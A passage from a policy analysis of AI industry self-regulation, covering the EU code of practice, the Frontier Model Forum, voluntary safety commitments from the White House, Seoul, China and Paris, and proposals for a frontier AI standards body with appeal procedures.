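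The Australian codes weaken the case for having industry write the first draft. The Commissioner had the power to refuse a code and used it, but the process still took years, and the government chose to stop using that process.

### The European Union's code for AI models

The EU set a similar deadline for AI, but it did not let companies write the code. Its 2024 AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. They must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though providers can contest this.

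Article 56 of the Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 that would explain how to meet these duties. If the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, was one of the experts responsible for safety. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including civil society groups and copyright holders, and model providers had their own workshops with the experts. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but before the Commission gained the power to replace it. The Commission found the code adequate, so it did not need that power.

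The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must consider four dangers in particular: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chapter also sets deadlines for the duty to report incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of its model.

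Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. The Commission told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment in the first year. This may explain why xAI, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, accepted the safety chapter. By signing, it took on few duties it did not already have and gained a simpler way to prove compliance.

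Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make sure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules. It is too early to tell whether companies that refused to sign will fare worse than those that signed.

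### Does a backstop make the talks a formality?

Critics say that if the state will get its way in the end, the firms are only guessing what the regulator wants to read, and it would be quicker for the regulator to write the rule. The last row of the table supports them, because when the state is certain to impose 45 days, the parties cannot agree on any other number.

Defenders of the approach reply that a backstop only needs to be credible, and works best when nobody has to use it. A fixed number of days also leaves other questions open, such as how much access the testers get. Both groups might prefer 30 days in which the testers could study the model's inner workings to 45 days in which they could only ask it questions. Firms are more likely than officials to know about such alternatives, and a sensible regulator would accept one that was at least as safe.

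The EU case supports this reply only weakly. The experts finished before the Commission could step in, but the Act's duties were about to bind the companies anyway, so the companies would have wanted to know how to comply even without a backstop. The Australian search engine code is better evidence, because the industry rewrote it within months when the Commissioner would otherwise have set a standard.

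Firms will find it hard to believe a regulator's threat to write its own rule if it lacks the staff to write a competent one. Australia's regulator had the staff but still took 18 months to bring its standards into force, and a company that gains from delay might accept having the industry's draft refused. A regulator can shorten this delay by preparing its own draft while the firms are still negotiating.

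### Extending an agreement to firms that did not sign

Several European governments can extend a wage agreement to employers who never signed it. In France, only about one worker in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all workers, largely because of these extensions.

Extending an agreement to outside firms makes its members more willing to accept a strict rule, because competitors can no longer undercut them by staying out. In the earlier five-firm example, extending the standard to the one outside firm would raise each member's gain from 2 to 4 and cut the outsider's from 8 to 4. Extension also gives outsiders a reason to join the talks, since they will have to follow the result anyway.

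Signatories can also use extension against their rivals. Large AI developers with several models on sale might agree to 60 days of testing if they knew a new competitor would run out of money while it waited. A government should therefore check who negotiated the agreement and what it would cost everyone else. Germany's labour ministry can extend a wage agreement only if this is in the public interest and a joint committee of employers and unions consents.

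Registration also made Australia's codes binding on companies that belonged to no association. Article 56 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" within the EU, but it is unclear from the article whether this would make the code compulsory for a company that refused to sign. The duties of Meta, which did not sign, come from the Act itself.

### Ordinary and final-offer arbitration

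In state arbitration, a public authority, or an arbitrator it appoints, makes a binding decision when the parties cannot agree. Suppose a newspaper publisher wants a platform to pay A$60 million a year for news and the platform offers A$20 million. Both think the amount the arbitrator considers fair is equally likely to be anywhere from A$30 million to A$50 million.

An ordinary arbitrator can award any amount. If the parties think she will split the difference, the platform can cut the award from 40 to 35 million by lowering its offer from 20 to 10 million. The publisher can raise the award by asking for more. Both therefore have a reason to take extreme positions and make no concessions before the hearing.

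In final-offer arbitration she must pick one of the two offers, so she picks the one closer to her own view.

| Platform offers (A$ million) | Publisher asks (A$ million) | Chance that the platform's offer wins | Average payment (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50% | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 75% | 37.5 |
| 30 | 50 | 50% | 40 |
| 40 | 50 | 75% | 42.5 |

The platform lowers its expected payment by raising its offer from 20 to 30 million, because the arbitrator becomes more likely to choose its figure. The publisher then does better by coming down from 60 to 50. Neither gains by moving further, as the last row shows for the platform. If both were confident that the arbitrator's view lay between 38 and 42 million, they would move to 38 and 42 for the same reason. They could then easily settle at 40 and avoid the cost of a hearing.

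In final-offer arbitration, the parties' offers converge only as far as the parties can predict the arbitrator's judgment. Major League Baseball has used this method for players' salaries since 1974, and most cases settle before a hearing. Clubs and players can both look up what similar players earn, which helps them predict what the arbitrator will decide.

### Australia's news bargaining code

In 2021, Australia passed a law that could force Google and Facebook into final-offer arbitration over payments for news. The Treasurer first had to designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with publishers and go to mediation. If both failed, a panel would normally have to choose one side's offer.

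Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week while Parliament was considering the bill. The government then agreed that the Treasurer would take existing deals into account before designating any company. Google and Meta signed deals with many publishers, and no Treasurer ever designated either company. No arbitrator heard a case, but the prospect of arbitration helped to secure a great deal of money for publishers.

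The deals with Meta expired in 2024, and Meta declined to renew them. The Treasurer could have designated the company, but Meta could have avoided the rules by removing news from its services, and publishers would then have lost readers as well as payments. Meta was already blocking news links in Canada after a similar law there (Thubron, *Australia gives Google, Meta, and TikTok a choice*). The government eventually conceded that the rules were "no longer working effectively" (Reuters, *Australia to charge big tech firms 2% levy*).

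In August 2026 Parliament passed a replacement that applies whether or not a platform carries news. It charges Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn 2.5 per cent of their Australian advertising revenue, but they can offset the charge by making deals with at least eight publishers. According to Business Day's *Australia to tax tech giants for unpaid local news content* (2026), each dollar that a platform pays a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one cancels A$2. No single deal can count for more than a quarter of the charge.

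A platform with A$1 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$25 million. It could cancel this by paying large publishers about A$16.7 million or smaller ones A$12.5 million, so it should prefer to make deals. Publishers as a group should prefer the charge, because the government passes the money on to them. The government estimated that deals would bring them A$200–250 million a year and the charge A$350–400 million, according to ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*. But a single publisher that refuses a deal may get nothing if the platform cancels its charge through deals with others. The scheme relies on publishers competing for deals, and would work less well if they refused together.

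Meta calls the charge "grossly unfair" and a "discriminatory tax". But it is a stronger threat than the earlier one, which a platform could escape by dropping news. To escape the charge, a platform would have to give up most of its Australian advertising business, a much bigger sacrifice. An AI developer facing a safety backstop might also withdraw from a small market, so the threat is more credible in countries where the developer would lose a lot by leaving.

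### Why a safety threshold is harder to arbitrate than a price

Any payment between A$20 million and A$60 million is workable, even if unfair, but a safety threshold works only if its parts fit together. An arbitrator who combines the test from one proposal with the pass mark from another may produce a rule that makes no sense. If she must choose one whole proposal, she may have to accept a serious flaw in it because the other is worse.

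An arbitrator of safety standards also has less evidence to work from than an arbitrator of news prices. Earlier deals give some idea of what news is worth, but no past cases show how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. The parties will find it hard to predict the arbitrator's view, so their final offers may stay far apart.

The most important difference is who a mistake harms. If the platform pays the publisher too much, most of the loss falls on the platform. But if two groups of developers propose 10 and 20 days of testing when a model needs 60, the arbitrator must choose a dangerous rule, and people who had no part in the dispute may suffer. To avoid this, she would need the power to reject both offers, and probably her own engineers to tell her when to use it, so she would be doing much of a regulator's work.

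Arbitration could still settle narrower disputes between developers, such as how to share the cost of a testing laboratory or what to pay an outside tester. A supervisor that can return an inadequate draft with reasons, as FERC does with electricity standards, is a better model for setting the threshold itself than an arbitrator who must choose between two drafts.

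## What have AI developers agreed among themselves so far?

AI developers have one standing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, and have made a series of promises, most of them at the invitation of a government. They have not yet written a joint safety threshold that a supervisor could send back for revision.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Five days earlier, they had promised the White House to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024.

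The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit under US tax law, the same category as a chamber of commerce. The Forum says that its members fund it through fees and that their representatives make up its operating board. Groups in this category may lobby, but the Forum says it does not. That is an advantage over the American Petroleum Institute, whose lobbying compromised its safety standards, though each Forum member still lobbies for itself.

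The definition of a frontier model limits who can join the Forum. In 2024 the Forum counted a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperformed every other model that had been widely available for at least a year. By that test, a developer would qualify in December 2026 if its best model outperformed every model widely available by December 2025. The test is easy to meet because models improve so quickly. xAI and several Chinese developers would probably pass, although they are not members. The founders also wanted members to show a strong commitment to safety, which is much harder to measure.

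In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for testing their models and responding to dangerous results. The reports cover risk thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and external assessments. They describe good practice but are not binding on members.

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is a March 2025 agreement on sharing information, which all its members signed. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards); threats from people trying to break into or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act without human direction. Members may share this information with each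 other but don't have to.

Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for biology and computer security questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

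The update contains no figures on how often members shared information, how many of them did, or whether a warning prevented an attack. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings without revealing their contents. Without even that number, outsiders have only the Forum's word that the exchange works. INPO's secrecy causes the same problem, though INPO at least sends in its own inspectors.

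The Frontier Model Forum does not inspect its members, and neither its account of its governance nor its announcement of the agreement mentions a penalty. It also has no duty to warn the public. The Forum published a brief on incident reporting in May 2026, according to a list in its *FMF Information Sharing*. But the Forum's published terms did not require OpenAI to report the June break-in at the Australian health website sooner than it did.

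### The White House commitments of 2023

The promise that preceded the Forum was one of eight that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple brought the total to 16 in 2024. The 16 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not xAI, which was just starting up, or any Chinese developer.

The companies promised to test models before release with outside help, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study the harm AI might do to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. They were to last until regulation covered substantially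 the same issues, and the text named nobody to check compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the academics Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst at protecting models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

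These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security might describe little of it in public, so the problem is probably smaller than the 17 per cent score suggests. Some of the 16 companies also build products on other companies' models and had less reason to protect models of their own. But rivals get little reassurance from a promise that nobody can check. The study recommends that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they keep their promises.

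A public promise can have legal consequences even without an enforcement clause. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers. It would have to show that the promise was specific enough to be broken and likely to affect customers' decisions. That would be hard with a promise as general as one to study the harm AI might do to society.

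### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments, and four others joined later. This broader group included xAI, the French developer Mistral, Samsung, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese company Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and explain how the company would keep the risk below them. If it could not, the company would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all.

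In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had therefore not published one, at least in a form METR recognised, although this was the easiest part of what they promised. xAI released a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August. But only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the commitments probably prompted several of the other nine, since most of those appeared close to the February 2025 deadline.

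*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the content of those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the Seoul text was much less detailed than the criteria. The study also estimated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already in the other frameworks. This is a good argument for the Forum's approach, since members could apparently improve a great deal by copying each other.

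Developers have weakened the promise to stop more than their other promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 likewise makes some of its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Both policies are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which contained no exception for careless rivals. Either company could correctly answer that it sets its own thresholds and may revise them, but this means the original promise did little to constrain it.

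### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests. A short report followed in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month, by which time anyone with a Google account could use the model.

In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside experts had tested the model. It had called the first release experimental. TIME reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received the model only after the release.

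Whether Google broke its commitments depends on how they are read. Under the Seoul text, companies were to be open about how they carried out their commitments and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved, "if at all". A company could read this as permission to leave governments out if it disclosed that it had done so. The 2023 promise to publish a report on every significant new model was more definite, but it had no deadline and didn't specify whether an experimental release counted.

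A broker accused of a similar breach would go before a FINRA panel, which would decide what the rule meant and apply that meaning to the next case. Nobody had the authority to do this for Google. The letter and the reply did not settle whether other developers could release a model first and report on it a month later.

### What Chinese developers promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and computer systems, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared the text with Western commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*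 (2025). The Chinese text has much in common with the White House commitments but lacks the Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks the company cannot control.

The Alliance is less independent of the state than the Frontier Model Forum. Government ministries guided its creation in 2017, and its secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. In Schmitter's terms, it is closer to state corporatism than to a club of firms, although companies do not have to join and it is not the only association in the field. A Chinese company may find it unwise to refuse when an institute of its own ministry asks it to sign, so signing is probably less voluntary than it is in California.

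The Alliance's commitments are not enforceable. Binding rules for Chinese developers come from the government, which since 2023 has required security assessments and registration for many AI services offered to the public. Those rules focus on content and social stability, while the Alliance's commitments cover testing of the model itself in more detail. Chinese developers have also generally published less about their safety tests than American ones, so there would be less evidence to score in a study like Wang and colleagues'.

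### Outside evaluators and auditors

By September 2026 the leading American developers were offering to accept more intrusive scrutiny than published reports. In an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the proposal in a post saying "Dario is right" but did not pledge there to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

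Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a different position, writing that Meta had delayed its own model for months to work on safety and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*). This is a fair criticism of companies that wait for their rivals. But rivals can't tell from it how careful Meta has been, because Meta alone decided how long to delay and when the model was safe enough.

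Embedded evaluators could be a real advance because they can see a company's daily routine, not just what managers prepare for a visit. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant for much the same reason. Those inspectors, however, work for the NRC and can call on its power to shut the plant. An evaluator that an AI company invites in will have less influence if the company can end the arrangement or veto what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI also made their pledges without a joint body to decide whether their evaluators had comparable access. Each company could therefore honour its promise in its own way without knowing whether the other had matched it.

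On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord has four layers of control, including each company's internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies are also to meet regularly. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to The Straits Times, but it has no legal force. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, did not sign.

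The accord borrows its structure from financial accounting. American public companies also have internal controls, a board committee that hires the auditor, and an outside firm that checks the accounts. That system relies on law as well as consent. After the fraud at Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to apply, but an AI auditor would first need an agreed definition of a safe model, which the accord does not provide.

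As of December 2026, it was too early to judge whether the companies were keeping either set of promises. The first useful evidence would be a published finding that the company it concerned would have preferred to keep private.

### The Paris call

On 9 November ten AI companies and the leaders of six countries signed a declaration at a meeting convened by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the opening paragraphs, which state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

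Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on a Canadian government statement, names the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four research and campaign groups also signed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly frontier developers. Synthesia, for example, makes video-production software, and Hugging Face runs a website where other people publish their models.

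*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, Paraguay, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the promises. Developers of advanced models agreed to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common evaluation framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. The governments also planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

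The repository is the most promising part. Each developer chooses its own tests and how to report the results, so a customer or a rival can rarely compare two models. Results in one format would expose weak performers, which the chemical industry's self-assessment forms never did. The repository's value depends heavily on who decides which results are sensitive, because a developer could withhold a bad result by calling it sensitive.

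*International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content, but told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

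BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. xAI, Amazon and Nvidia are also absent from the list of companies. The US treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but attending did not always mean signing. Global News names Japan among the countries that endorsed the call, but the Canadian statement and BetaKit do not. Japan's prime minister stressed at the time that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Global News may have counted a participant as a signatory, or Japan may have added its support separately, since the call stayed open to new signatories.

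### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

Reports conflict more seriously about the ten AI principles that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. He had gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions on the text.

LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that the companies, including Nvidia, "have agreed" on the principles. The Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV as *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* is more cautious, saying that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "on hand" when the foundation published them. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles but that none formally signed them. It adds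 that royal sources treated the companies' drafting work and presence at the reception as signs of voluntary support.

"Agreed" most likely means that the companies approved of the text without signing it, which would make these accounts compatible. The available evidence does not support calling them signatories. Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Arm also sent people to the reception. Reports of the guest list do not mention Meta or xAI.

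Some of the principles are fairly specific. Humans must actually make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or liberty. Limits on AI that helps build biological weapons, copies itself without permission or attacks critical systems should rest on international agreement. Developers and the businesses that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National, though a court would need to define that phrase much more precisely. The principles contain no duty to report and no means of enforcement. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that they were never meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

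Developers can informally approve the same statement and still disagree about how to make AI safe. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind, can both support a statement that AI should be safe by design. But according to Freedom Bunker, Huang argued at the September meeting that each company is responsible for releasing its products safely, and he opposed a coordinated pause. Hassabis wants international standards.

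### Wide assent, little joint checking

| Arrangement | Developers taking part | Some that did not | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Chinese developers | Nobody |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | xAI, Chinese developers | Nobody appointed; academics scored public evidence |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, including Zhipu and xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Nobody appointed; researchers graded the frameworks |
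| Chinese commitments, 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Foreign developers | No published independent check |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Meta, xAI | Evaluators inside each company |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | Each company's board and outside auditor |
| Paris call, 2026 | Ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI | Independent experts, under a framework still to be written |
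| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No formal signatories | Meta and xAI not reported as present | Nobody |

None of these arrangements lets developers punish one that breaks its promise. In the five-firm example's terms, the fine is zero, and until the autumn of 2026 the chance of being caught depended on journalists, academics and campaigners. The only remaining deterrent is the threat to a company's reputation. OpenAI's high score in the study by Wang and colleagues suggests that well-known companies respond to this threat, though the average score suggests that many others don't respond much.

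Companies also seem more willing to sign agreements that commit them to less. Meta accepted the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord, but refused the EU's code of practice, which explains how to meet legal duties backed by fines. This pattern is not reliable, since Google signed the EU's code but did not sign the Paris call, which has no sanctions. Politics, timing or dislike of a particular clause may explain some absences better than the burden of compliance.

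Defenders of these arrangements reply that other industries began the same way. Nobody knows enough to write a rule worth enforcing until engineers have learned what works and companies have found that they can share information without being cheated. The electricity industry's decades of voluntary standards gave the regulator a tested set of rules to make compulsory. If a law had made detailed AI tests compulsory in 2023, it would have fixed in place tests that were out of date within months.

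Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents and later became a basis for law. Three companies invented them, the Seoul commitments spread them to others, and the EU then used them in drafting its code of practice. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators could act quickly because companies had already shown that such frameworks were practical.

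Precedent gives less support to the claim that checking has to wait. INPO began evaluating plants the year after its founding, when its members had little experience of inspecting one another. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to reach an agreement on sharing information and, after more than three years, has no inspections. This is partly excusable, because its members compete far more fiercely than nuclear utilities did in 1980 and antitrust law makes their lawyers cautious. The electricity standards are also an awkward example, because Congress made them compulsory only after the blackout of 2003.

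The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be the first of these arrangements to centre on joint evaluation. All three companies have promised some form of independent testing since 2023, so they would find it hard to object in principle, but they have never had to accept a result that a body shared with their competitors could use against them.

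## What bodies have been proposed for frontier AI, and who would control them?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the latest of several safety bodies proposed for AI developers in 2026. A federal agency would have supervised the earlier ones, but the Standards Authority would reportedly have no supervisor.

### How the plan lost its supervisor

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, published a proposal on 29 April for Congress to create a new agency and make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organisation under it. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, a discussion group, as that organisation, which would give the Forum legal force.

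In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, with a structure copied from FINRA's. In a personal essay in July, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He told Axios that he wanted it working by the end of the year. Days later, according to Thomas, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The proposed regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the idea.

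Both the companies and the government had reason to want a settled procedure. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, but a developer could not have known in advance what would trigger such an order or how to appeal it.

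The federal plan nevertheless stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li Jia attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. These explanations are compatible, and both come from The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. It is unclear whether the order would have carried out Bessent's plan or a different one. Hassabis had meanwhile stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

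Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued planning a standards body without the government. They had been discussing one before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The firmest evidence for the plan is OpenAI's statement of 15 September, reported by The Straits Times. The body's name, functions and timetable come from The Information's unnamed sources. No public report appears to have confirmed a launch by early December.

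By then the White House accord had given the companies a second forum for writing standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* quotes the accord's commitment that signatories "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The signatories include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are not among the Standards Authority's founders. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January. The Standards Authority is meant to set qualifications for auditors, but the companies will probably have chosen their auditors before it exists.

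### The designs side by side

The table refers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

| | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Hassabis, July | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Developers above limits that could include computing power, revenue and research spending | Developers above a limit on computing power; the supervisor can add others | Not detailed, though the rules would also cover foreign models | Nobody by law; membership terms undecided |
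| Board | One seat per firm, plus independents | Elected industry seats and an independent majority | Eminent scientists, including Turing Award winners | Not settled |
| Who writes and approves rules | The body writes; a new agency approves | The body writes; an agency built from CAISI approves | The body, under federal supervision | The Authority, with no government approval |
| Testing before release | Extra tests for a model that crosses a danger threshold | A set of safety tests, even for models used only inside the company | Standards that models must meet | Support for outside testers; it may also test models itself |
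| Enforcement | Suspension of the model, fines, in extreme cases a ban on the firm | Lighter penalties from the body, heavy ones mainly from the agency | Not described | Powers not set out |
| Funding | Fees from developers | A levy on companies that provide computing power | The industry | Not reported |

Thomas revised much of his design in three months. He expects the body to have perhaps a dozen members. If each held a board seat and independents outnumbered them by two, the board would need 26 people, which helps explain why he now prefers elections. In April he also wanted to leave CAISI as it was and create a new agency as supervisor, but by July he thought a wholly new one could take years. He rejects the SEC, Bessent's reported choice, because it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats.

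### One model from submission to appeal

Under Thomas's scheme, a developer might train a model that is good at biology when the body has a rule on biological risk. Technical staff would have drafted that rule with help from engineers on loan from the developers, and both the board and the supervisor would have approved it.

The developer runs the body's biology benchmark, and the model scores above the limit. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results before release. In the July version, the model would have to pass even if only the developer's own staff would use it. The employee who signs off the results might need a licence from the body and could lose it for signing carelessly.

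Examiners who did not design the tests then check the developer's work, and they can also look at how it chose its data and trained the model. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that disagrees first enters talks to fix the problem. Thomas expects formal hearings to be rare. After a hearing, the developer can appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

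If the developer releases the model without finishing the tests, the April version lets the body suspend it and impose a fine. In July, Thomas left suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor, while the body would order extra testing or closer monitoring. The supervisor could also act if the body did nothing.

Thomas sets no time limit for an appeal and does not settle whether the model stays off the market during it. In one FINRA case the SEC took 11 years. A model kept off the market may be out of date before a court hears the case, so the developer will usually give in to the examiners even when they are wrong. But if the model stays available, the harm may happen before the ruling. For a catastrophic risk it makes sense to keep the model back, but then the appeal should take weeks. Suspending an open-weight model also does little, because people who have downloaded it can go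 on using it.

Another weakness of the appeal to the board is that some board members come from the developer's rivals. A company that gains from a rival's delay is a poor judge of whether the delay is fair, and it may also go easy on the rival in the hope of the same treatment later. Thomas nevertheless counts rivalry as an advantage, since each company wants the others scrutinised and will press the body to enforce its rules. FINRA puts industry people on its hearing panels too, but it has about 3,200 firms from which to find two panellists who don't compete with the accused, whereas there may be none among a dozen AI developers.

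### A federal agency instead

Amodei has favoured a federal agency with the power to block releases. Competitors would have no vote on its decisions, so rivals would not be judging each other. The Fable 5 episode shows that the government can already force a model off the market. A statute could specify the grounds for doing so, the evidence the agency needs and the developer's right of appeal.

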